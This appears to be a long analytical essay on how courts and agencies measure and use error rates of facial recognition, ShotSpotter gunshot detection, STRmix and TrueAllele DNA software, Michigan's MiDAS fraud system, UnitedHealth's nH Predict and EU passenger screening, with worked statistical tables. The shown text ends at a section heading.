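### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop. A facial recognition search had returned his old driving licence photograph. Garvie (2023) describes how detectives then showed a set of photographs to a woman who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, in effect repeating the software's comparison by eye.

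Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Police there may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before holding a line-up. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

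The line-up rule directly addresses the problem of lookalikes. It came after Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, following a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. The ACLU argues in its *Woodruff v. Oliver* brief that neither step can justify an arrest, even when the witness agrees with the software.

The settlement sets no maximum error rate, and its rules bind only Detroit. The audit may be its most useful term for measuring accuracy. Lesley counts 14 publicly known wrongful arrests across the country after false matches, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or how many arrests facial recognition has led to. An audit of every warrant in one city would count those arrests there, and it could give an error rate if the auditors also established which of the people arrested were innocent.

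## The "known error rate" test for gunshot detectors and DNA software in US courts

In the face recognition cases, prosecutors usually kept the software's results away from the jury, so judges rarely had to decide whether the software was reliable enough to admit as evidence. Prosecutors do show juries results from gunshot detectors and DNA software, and a defendant can ask the judge to exclude them.

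A federal judge then applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The side offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed things a judge may weigh:

- whether people can test the method, and have tested it
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
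- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for keeping errors down
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

No single factor decides the matter, and the Supreme Court didn't set a maximum error rate.

Federal courts had previously used the Frye test, named after a 1923 case about an early lie detector. Under Frye, the only question is whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method. California, Illinois and New York are among the states that still use a version of it. In 2021 a California appeal court emphatically declined to switch to Daubert, according to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. A judge applying Frye doesn't have to ask for an error rate. Scientists presumably wouldn't accept a method that is often wrong, but the judge relies on their opinion and may never see the figures.

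### What ShotSpotter's 97% counts

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire in more than 100 American cities. An algorithm identifies possible gunshots and locates them, mainly by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. A company reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, acknowledges that fireworks can cause false alerts.

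SoundThinking's reply to its critics, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, puts the system's accuracy above 97% nationally. It also gives a "false positive rate" of 0.5% over four years across all customers, which it credits to the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics. The 0.5% appears to be the share of alerts that weren't gunfire, which would mean a precision of 99.5%. The other errors reflected in the accuracy figure are presumably shootings that the system missed or put in the wrong place.

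Both figures count an error only when a police department reports one. If a tenth of all alerts were false and officers reported one false alert in 20, the company would record a rate of 0.5%. Officers have little reason to report most false alerts, because an officer who finds nothing at the scene usually can't tell whether the sound was a firework or a shot.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) reports a very different figure, with evidence of a gun crime found in 9.1% of police responses to alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts, recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. The 9.1% is a share of all the alerts, including the 8,346 without a recorded outcome. Among alerts with an outcome, the share is 10.9%.

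SoundThinking replies that finding no evidence doesn't mean there was no shot. The gunman may have picked up his shell casings, witnesses may have left, and officers may have arrived late or searched briefly. This is a good objection to the claim that 90% of the alerts were false, but it also weakens the company's own figure, because the errors counted in it depend on what the same officers could establish at the same scenes.

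The two figures can be compared using the rate at which officers find evidence after real gunfire. If officers never find evidence after a false alert, the share of alerts that were real gunfire is 10.9% divided by that rate.

| Real shootings at which officers find evidence | Alerts that were real gunfire |
| --- | --- |
| 11% | 99% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 22% |

The company's 0.5% figure can be right for Chicago only if officers found evidence at about one real shooting in nine. That is possible, and Chicago could have checked it by counting how often officers found casings at shootings that several residents had reported by phone.

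A Brookings Institution paper that the inspector cites used ShotSpotter's own data to count gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, and found that only 12.4% led to an emergency call. People may rarely report gunfire, which would help the company by explaining why so few alerts have witnesses. But the rate could also be low because many of the alerts were fireworks, which few people would have called about either.

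New York's figures are similar to Chicago's. Of the 940 alerts that officers responded to in June 2023, 13% were confirmed shootings, and the best month reviewed reached 20%, Smart Cities Dive reported. SoundThinking said the city was using the wrong metrics. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that the company mostly met its contractual targets, but those targets measure missed shootings, not whether alerts lead to confirmed ones. In the later *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, said this gave the company a significant incentive to over-report. This is another case of the threshold trade-off, because a supplier penalized for misses but not for false alerts does best by sending an alert whenever its reviewer is in doubt.

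### The wrong error rate for Hardy

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hardy* (2021) concerned a shooting in Oakland. An undercover officer saw Kawan Hardy fire a handgun, and a liquor store's video supported the officer's account. But most of Hardy's 236-month sentence was for assault with a semi-automatic firearm, and the only unambiguous evidence that the gun was semi-automatic was ShotSpotter's audio recording.

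The trial judge had let the jury hear the ShotSpotter evidence without first holding a hearing on its scientific reliability. The California Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake and could have affected the verdict, so it reversed the conviction on that count. It sent the case back for a hearing under California's version of the Frye test. If the evidence passed, the trial judge could reinstate the conviction.

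Even if the 97% figure had been measured perfectly, it would have been of little use at that hearing, because it describes how well the system detects and locates gunfire, and everyone already knew where and when Hardy had fired. The judge needed to know how often someone working from a street recording mistakes another kind of gun for a semi-automatic. Measuring that requires a separate test with recordings of known guns.

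Nebraska's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *State v. Hill* (2014), which the California Court of Appeal cites in *Hardy*. The Nebraska court applied a test like Daubert and upheld a trial judge's decision to admit ShotSpotter evidence. The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Nebraska trial judge had considered the system's reliability before the trial and the California trial judge hadn't.

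In the MacArthur Justice Center's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021), community groups supported an Illinois defendant named Williams who wanted a Frye hearing on ShotSpotter. Prosecutors dropped the case that summer, so the court did not rule on the system's accuracy.

### Eight or nine cells on a gun

Error rates are much better measured for DNA software than for gunshot detectors, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the software gets the answer right.

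The best-known ruling is *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Daniel Gissantaner's criminal record barred him from owning a gun. After he argued with neighbours, police found a pistol in his house, in a chest belonging to his roommate. An analyst judged that DNA swabbed from the gun came from three people. The smallest contributor had left 7% of it, or about eight or nine cells.

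In a mixture like this, the fragments of different people's DNA overlap, and some fragments don't show up at all. Analysts used to compare such mixtures by eye, which worked poorly with more than two people. The state police laboratory used STRmix, a program from New Zealand. It tries a huge number of combinations of DNA profiles, gives more weight to those that fit the data well, and compares the result with the suspect's profile.

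The program outputs a likelihood ratio. Gissantaner's was 49 million, which means the DNA result was 49 million times more probable if he had contributed to the mixture than if he hadn't.

As with a camera alert, the odds that Gissantaner's DNA was in the mixture are the likelihood ratio times the odds before the test. If police had picked him at random from a region of a million people, any of whom could have been the third contributor, the odds before the test would be about 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying by 49 million gives odds of 49 to 1, or a 98% probability. Since he lived in the house where police found the gun, the odds before the test should be much higher, and the result would be close to certainty.

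The certainty is about whether Gissantaner's DNA was in the mixture, but he was charged with possessing the gun. As the judges explained, his roommate could have picked up his cells by shaking hands with him or sharing kitchen items, and then transferred them to the gun. The software can't determine whether his DNA got there this way or because he handled the gun, and its error rate doesn't cover that question.

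### The 1% false inclusion rate

The trial judge, Janet Neff, excluded the DNA result. She thought the laboratory hadn't shown that STRmix worked for a contributor this small, and the laboratory's summary of its own tests gave no false positive rate for comparable mixtures. The appeal judges reversed her decision, relying on a study in which the software correctly excluded 99.1% of people who weren't in a mixture and falsely included about 1%.

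The figures match those of Noël, Noël and colleagues (2019), in *STRmix™ put to the test*. They compared each of 24 difficult mixtures, with four known or apparent contributors, against 300,000 computer-generated profiles of non-contributors. The judges wrote as if these profiles came from real people. Of the 7.2 million comparisons, about 65,000 gave a likelihood ratio above 1.

This 1% is the wrong error rate for Gissantaner, and it makes the evidence against him look weaker than it was. It counts every ratio above 1 as a false inclusion, even a ratio of 2. The relevant rate is how often an innocent person gets a ratio of 49 million. The judges recognized this, noting that most of the false inclusions had low ratios.

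There is a mathematical limit on how often a high likelihood ratio can be wrong. The ratio for a result is its probability if the person contributed to the mixture, divided by its probability if they didn't. The average ratio for a non-contributor is 1, because multiplying each ratio by the non-contributor's probability of that result gives the contributor's probability, and the contributor's probabilities add up to 1. A non-contributor therefore has at most a 1 in 49 million chance of getting a ratio of 49 million.

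The limit holds only if the software's model of DNA mixtures is right, and 7.2 million comparisons are too few to check it directly at 49 million. The number of mixtures also matters, because testing 24 of them against more innocent profiles won't reveal whether STRmix handles a certain kind of mixture badly.

Smaller ratios can be checked by testing people who weren't in the mixture. *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* reports 1,257 such comparisons using STRmix. Seventeen gave a ratio above 1, and the highest was 587. By the rule above, ratios of 587 or more should turn up about twice at most in a test of that size, so this result is reassuring. Fourteen of the 17 came from four-person mixtures, which made up only 40% of the comparisons. A second program, EuroForMix, gave 209 ratios above 1 on the same material.

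### Who did the studies

More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered STRmix by the time of Gissantaner's hearing, but the appeal judges identified only "at least two" by people who had not helped develop it. Noël and colleagues appear to be one of these independent teams. *Internal validation of STRmix™* (Moretti, Just and colleagues, 2017) describes the FBI's own tests, which the judges cited as evidence that the software works on small contributions of DNA. Three of the program's developers co-wrote the paper.

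Neff thought testing should be independent of the developers. The appeal judges held that peer review was enough, and added that the main developer, John Buckleton, was a civil servant whose agency had no obvious interest in convicting people. Independent testing matters whatever Buckleton's motives, because peer reviewers can catch a bad argument in a paper but don't choose the DNA mixtures or rerun the software. An independent team might choose harder mixtures.

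The appeal judges also considered the laboratory's missing false positive rates. They wrote that the government might or might not have "the precise false-positive rates," but thought the gap was a matter for cross-examination either way. They reasoned that Daubert requires a testable method, so disputes about the quality of the testing normally go to the jury.

This seems the weakest part of the ruling. Rule 702 also requires that a method be reliably applied to the case at hand, and the best evidence of that would have been the laboratory's error rate on mixtures like this one. The judges instead had the laboratory's tests on mixtures with even smaller contributors and the pooled results of 31 other laboratories. But a jury is badly placed to estimate the missing error rate.

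Two years later the federal rules committee amended Rule 702 to state explicitly that the judge must find its requirements met, partly because many courts had been leaving that decision to juries.

### One error in 146 trillion

The amendment doesn't seem to have changed the outcome in DNA cases. In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele, a rival program, gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The Third Circuit held that the evidence was admissible and that any flaws should be addressed in cross-examination.

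They relied on a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000, from a 2014 study. The government's expert, who founded the company that makes TrueAllele, conducted the study with Virginia's state forensic laboratory. He was an author of seven of the eight peer-reviewed validation studies before the court. He estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's.

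No experiment could confirm that number. It comes from the software's model and leaves out other mistakes, such as swapped or contaminated samples. If a laboratory mixed up samples in a way that implicated the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, an innocent person would get a damning result about that often, whatever ratio the software printed. Anderson's lawyers argued that the error rates ignored operators' mistakes and software bugs. The judges called this speculation because the defence hadn't identified a mistake in his case.

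The judges also refused Anderson access to the source code. His lawyers had been offered a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with, and five other programs had given similar ratios for the same samples. Such tests and comparisons measure errors better than reading the source code does.

In the ruling, the judges repeated the government expert's explanation that a match with Anderson was 11.5 trillion times "more probable than a coincidental match". This wording could easily mislead a jury because it sounds like the odds that the DNA was his, which also depend on the other evidence.

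In 2024, however, the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, found in *United States v. Russell* that a trial judge was wrong to admit STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing, and that the error wasn't harmless. The court drew on a draft NIST report that criticised the lack of public data for independently assessing such programs, a criticism NIST kept in its final report.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to what experts say. A police officer who only presses a button and prints the result isn't an expert, so it's unclear whether the judge has to check the software's reliability. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules gives face recognition as an example.

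The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. An early wording, in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covers "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness, the judge must find that it meets the Rule 702 standard. The wording exempts the output of basic scientific instruments. The committee published a similar draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments.

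The most common objection was that the rule covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the draft didn't define "machine" and, read literally, would cover a computer printout. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) summarises the other disagreements. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said prosecutors were already using AI results without experts. Commenters also disagreed about whether every case should need an expert or whether good validation tests should be enough.

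The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version:

- applies to "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a federal statute
- keeps the four Rule 702 requirements
- ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, with other proof allowed only in exceptional circumstances
- requires reasonable notice to the other side

An accompanying note says the other proof could be "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". The note doesn't specify how low the rate must be or which error rate counts. ShotSpotter's 0.5% error rate would sound low to most judges.

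The note is more useful where it tells judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the tests took place in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. Those were Neff's two main concerns in Gissantaner. The proposed rule wouldn't have applied to her case, because the prosecution had an expert. If the committee adopted it as written, a judge might scrutinize a printout more closely than the Sixth Circuit wanted Neff to scrutinize an expert's analysis, even though the formal standard is the same.

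The committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment yet and planned to discuss it with technical experts on 15 October 2026, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

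In an abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that there is a gap, giving the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He proposes to close the gap with hearsay law, which limits the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

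## Error rates drawn from overturned decisions: Michigan fraud flags and UnitedHealth

Laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures whose contributors they know, but there are no known correct answers for benefit fraud or for how many days of nursing an injured patient needs, so people often estimate the error rate from decisions that were later overturned. The result depends on which decisions were reviewed. Michigan re-examined more than 22,000 fully automated fraud findings and found 93% of them wrong. Patients suing the health insurer UnitedHealth allege a similar error rate, 90%, but they infer it from the few people who appealed.

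### How a mismatch became fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. The software looked for cases where a claimant's information didn't match the employer's. Steve Gray, a lawyer who worked with claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the software then issued a fraud finding "without any human intervention". In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times the yearly average.

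A mismatch can be innocent, because employers report wages by the quarter and claimants report them by the week. Claimants in *Cahoo*, a federal lawsuit, alleged that the software spread quarterly pay evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other nine. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay is $400 a week, so she seems to have hidden $400 in every week she claimed benefits.

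Even a real discrepancy isn't fraud unless the person meant to deceive. According to the *Cahoo* claimants, MiDAS determined intent by sending an online questionnaire and treating people who didn't respond as guilty, although many no longer checked their accounts.

The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The state collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Government Technology reports that officials would neither confirm nor deny a fault in transferring records from a 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS, though appeal decisions and internal documents pointed to one.

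### What the 93% covers

The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 93% error rate applies to findings that the computer made alone. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied the rate to the state's fraud findings in general.

At that point the possible error rate for the whole set covered a much wider range, from 39% to 97%. About 20,900 findings were known to be wrong. The rate would have been 39% if the other 31,200 were all right and 97% if they were all wrong.

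Staff had played some part in most of the remaining cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency finished its review in August 2017. WKAR (2017), a Michigan public broadcaster, reports that the review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed, and that the state reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%.

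That total mixes automated cases with cases handled by staff. If it includes all 22,427 of the earlier cases, the state reversed about 23,100 of the other 39,600, which gives a rough reversal rate of 58% for cases handled by staff. The estimate is rough partly because 62,000 is more than the 53,633 findings from the MiDAS period, so the review probably included some other cases.

The 58% error rate is lower than 93%, but most findings were still wrong. The difference doesn't prove that staff caught errors, because the agency may have given them stronger cases to begin with. "Some level of staff involvement" could also describe anything from a full review to one entry in a file.

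The 93% is the share of automated fraud findings that were wrong, so their precision was about 7%. If MiDAS had checked a million honest claimants, the same 20,900 mistakes would give a false positive rate of about 2%.

A reversal may not mean that the claimant was honest. The agency reviewed its own decisions, and it may have reversed some because the file contained no proof of intent. The difference hardly matters for someone whose wages the state was garnishing, since the state should not have imposed the penalty without proof.

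The 44,000 reversals are especially useful because none of the people affected had appealed, so an error rate calculated from appeals would have missed all of them. In Michigan, at least, failing to appeal was very weak evidence that the decision was right.

### Bauserman and Cahoo

Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, had asked for the first review; no judge ordered it, unlike the re-checks of ration cards in India. In January 2017 a federal judge, Robert Cleland, approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting until staff had reviewed each case and sent the claimant a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). The agreement also made permanent a change from August 2015, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide alone, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud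 cases* (2017).

People who wanted compensation had to bring separate cases. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman and two other claimants argued that the state had violated their right to due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to respond before the state takes someone's property. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* made a similar argument against officials and the companies behind the software.

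Neither argument depends on an error rate. If the state denies someone a fair hearing, they have a claim even if they would have lost the hearing. The 93% figure mattered more for the scale of the harm, because it suggested that most of the people affected had also lost money they didn't owe.

The issue in *Bauserman* was whether people could sue the state for money, and in July 2022 the court held that they could. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* describes the ruling as covering most violations of the state constitution by state officers. Michigan then settled for $20 million. In *Cahoo*, the Sixth Circuit let the claimants' due process claim proceed in 2019, but the case appears to have ended in 2023 with a ruling for the defendants.

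### The 90% in the UnitedHealth case

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. The company paid for less than three weeks of skilled nursing care that July, then decided he didn't need more. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

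His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They say UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth let a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care.

In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say the companies know that the model "has a 90% error rate". They base this figure on an allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed in internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand. They also cite a senator's statement that patients win over 80% of appeals against refusals to approve care in advance.

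The plaintiffs add that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Those plans mostly cover people under 65, and the claims they deny include many small bills. Patients facing a nursing home bill of $12,000 a month may well appeal more often.

By September 2026, "BREAKING" posts online were presenting the allegation that an AI had a 90% error rate as news, although the lawsuit was nearly three years old (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*).

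### What 200 appeals can show

If the plaintiffs' figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. If the appeal decisions are also correct, 180 of the denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has checked the other 99,800.

Based on the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 ÷ 100,000), if all the unappealed decisions were right, to 99.98% (99,980 ÷ 100,000), if all of them were wrong.

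If a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals they win, the error rate lies between a × r and a × r + (1 − a). The bounds differ by 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed.

| Denials appealed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% |

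(Patients win 90% of appeals in every row.)

To get from these limits to a single estimate, one has to know how the people who appeal differ from those who don't. The 90% would apply to all denials only if patients were equally likely to appeal a wrong denial and a right one. Otherwise the estimate changes a great deal:

| Chance of appealing a wrong denial, compared with a right one | Error rate among all denials |
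| --- | --- |
| half | 95% |
| the same | 90% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 50 times | 15% |

If people tend to appeal when they have a good case, as is usually assumed, then 90% overstates the error rate. A doctor or hospital is also more likely to help with a strong appeal. A case worker filed the successful appeal for one plaintiff, Darlene Buckner, after heart surgery. But the patients who most need care may also be the least able to appeal, and the plaintiffs allege that the insurer relies on this. Michigan's experience suggests that this effect can be large, though people there may not have appealed because they hadn't seen the notice.

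The assumption that appeals are decided correctly is also doubtful here, because the plaintiffs further allege that the company usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches an administrative law judge, so that no case reaches a court. If so, patients would win nearly all such appeals whether or not the denials were right.

The 90% figure also leaves out decisions by the independent review organisations that hear many of these disputes first. In the accounts of Lokken, Buckner, Glennette Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, patients won two initial appeals to these organisations and lost at least six, not counting repeat reviews. These cases can't be a fair sample either, since people whose appeals succeed have less reason to sue.

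### Whose error it would be

A wrong denial is an error by nH Predict only if the program caused it. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a planning aid that helps staff anticipate when patients will go home and what care they will need there. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 medical directors, doctors who, according to the company, decide without relying on nH Predict.

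If that is right, even a 90% error rate among denials would measure the doctors' mistakes. But the company also says that coordinators use the program to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care. A prediction could therefore affect when a doctor first considers ending payment, without deciding the outcome. A patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage that day, but would probably keep it for another week if the review were on day 21.

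Comparing the predicted length of stay with the actual one would be a poor test of the predictions if the plaintiffs are right that managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted days. Payment would then stop at about the predicted date, most patients would leave, and the program would look almost perfectly accurate.

The patients' lawyers also point to denial rates, which don't depend on appeals. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth started managing this care for the company in July 2019. If every denial above the 2019 rate was wrong and every other denial was right, 62% of the 2022 denials were wrong. UnitedHealth could reply that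 it had approved too much care before. The Senate figure also covers rehabilitation hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict.

### What the judges allowed

Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), let the patients proceed with two of their seven claims, for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, and the patients can try to prove that a program made them instead.

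Tunheim dismissed the other five claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. Deciding the insurance bad faith claim, for example, would have required him to judge whether the denials were reasonable. The dismissed claims were therefore the ones that depended most on an error rate. Under the surviving claims, the company could lose if software made the decisions, even if every denial was medically right. Accuracy might still affect damages, because a patient whose care a doctor would also have denied has arguably lost less.

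Patients normally have to complete the Medicare appeals process before they sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that the insurer sent a new denial whenever a patient won. At this stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the 90% figure or any other allegation in the complaint was accurate.

The plaintiffs then asked for the company's internal documents. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the request in her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, dated 9 March 2026.

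| Ordered | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| its development, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | documents on compliance with generally accepted standards of medical practice |
| records of the company's AI Review Board about it | internal investigations of other algorithms |
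| government investigations of AI in decisions on care after hospital | the company's general financial data |
| names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | names of the staff involved for every patient |

Elkins didn't mention an error rate or order the company to calculate one. If the company or its review board has ever tested how accurate the predictions are, the results should be among the documents in the first column. If nobody has tested them, the plaintiffs will get no figure, and they can't rebuild the model to test it without the data they were refused.

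As with COMPAS, the refusal to order disclosure of the source code matters less. Elkins also rejected the request for documents on medical standards as too broad and too burdensome. That ruling may matter more, because the documents could have included checks on whether the denials were justified.

The company had 21 days to comply, but the court extended the deadline in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name experts in support of a class action. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on the merits.

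### A sample that would settle it

A random sample of all the denials would replace the range of 0.18% to 99.98% with a usable estimate. The sample has to include patients who didn't appeal, and they would make up nearly all of it. If 0.2% of patients appeal, a random sample of 385 denials would contain fewer than one appeal on average.

For a margin of error e, at the usual 95% confidence level, the sample needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e² cases, where p is the true error rate. Since p is unknown, the safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest sample:

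| Margin of error | Denials to review |
| --- | --- |
| ± 10 percentage points | 97 |
| ± 5 points | 385 |
| ± 3 points | 1,068 |
| ± 2 points | 2,401 |
| ± 1 point | 9,604 |

The total number of denials hardly matters once it is large, so 385 would do for 100,000 denials or a million.

Independent doctors would then apply Medicare's coverage rules to each patient's records as they stood on the day of the denial. The doctors shouldn't see the program's prediction or the result of any appeal, and at least two should read each file, because the estimate depends on their judgement. Interviews can't replace the records, because some of the patients have died. Clemens, Perry and William Hull were plaintiffs in their own names in 2024, but their estates now represent them, according to the list of parties in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

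Missing records add uncertainty that a larger sample can't remove. If 10% of the files are missing, the range of possible error rates widens by 10 points, for the same reason it widens when denials aren't appealed. Some basic facts may also need checking. According to the complaint, the insurer refused Perry rehabilitation at a New Mexico hospital, but the company says its records show it approved the request.

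This review would show how often the denials were wrong, but the contract claims depend on who made them. For the same patients, the reviewers could record the discharge date nH Predict predicted, the date of the company's review and the date payment stopped. If payment tended to stop on the predicted date even for patients who plainly needed longer, the company's account would be hard to believe. The company also says coordinators stopped using the program for advance approvals in May 2023, so reviewers could compare 385 refusals from before then with 385 from after. This would measure the change in the error rate to within about seven percentage points. A drop wouldn't prove that the program was responsible for the earlier errors, because other things may have changed at the same time.

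The parties already have part of what they need to estimate an error rate. UnitedHealth has offered data on how many notices ending coverage it sent and a sample of patients' records, and Elkins has ordered it to name the staff involved in 300 patients' cases. If the parties picked those 300 at random and doctors reviewed their files, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Her order doesn't require random selection or a medical review, so the two sides would have to agree on both or ask her to order them.

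## European courts on passenger screening and number-plate matching

The European Union can measure the error rate of its air passenger screening because officials must check every match the computer makes before anyone acts on it. In 2018 and 2019, these reviews found that at least five out of six people flagged had been matched wrongly. The EU's highest court cited that figure in 2022 when it decided how governments may use the system. In a case on police cameras that read number plates, Germany's constitutional court had a higher error figure, about 99% of alerts, but it decided the case on other grounds.

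### Five out of six

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) lists 19 kinds of data it can contain, including the payment method, travel agent, seat, baggage and travelling companions. Under the EU's PNR Directive, airlines send these records to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which describe, for example, what a smuggler's booking tends to look like. It might flag one passenger for sharing a name with a wanted man and another for buying a certain kind of ticket on a certain route.

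In July 2017, Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the directive. The Belgian judges referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The five-out-of-six figure comes from a working document that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published with its 2020 review of the directive. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* mistakenly calls this document an impact assessment. The directive required the Commission to examine the quality of the screening and governments to supply statistics. In Bridges, by contrast, a constable had to compile the figures himself, and nobody had counted the faces scanned.

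The figure is a share of alerts, so precision was at most 17%. Even that overstates it, because the matches that survived review were only those officials thought worth following up. The figure also seems to combine the two kinds of match, which go wrong in different ways. A date of birth can settle whether a passenger is the wanted man, but when a booking fits the criteria there is often no such fact to check, so the reviewer has to judge whether the passenger looks suspicious enough.

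EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that an error rate this high should be ample proof that the screening is unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The court disagreed because the screening had already helped identify passengers who posed a risk and officials checked the results. The court did accept that the false matches limited the system's usefulness.

An example with invented numbers supports the court on this point. Suppose the software screens a million passengers, 100 of whom the police would want to examine. It flags all 100, plus 500 others. Five out of six matches are wrong, yet the false positive rate is only 1 in 2,000, and a flagged passenger is about 1,700 times as likely as a random one to be of interest. If only 50 of the million were of interest, about ten out of 11 of the same software's matches would be wrong. A legal limit on the share of wrong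 matches would therefore be harder for a government to meet if fewer criminals were on its flights.

EDRi's objection is stronger when it concerns the number of people affected. At the hypothetical rate, screening 100 million passengers would lead officials to look more closely at 50,000 innocent people.

### The conditions

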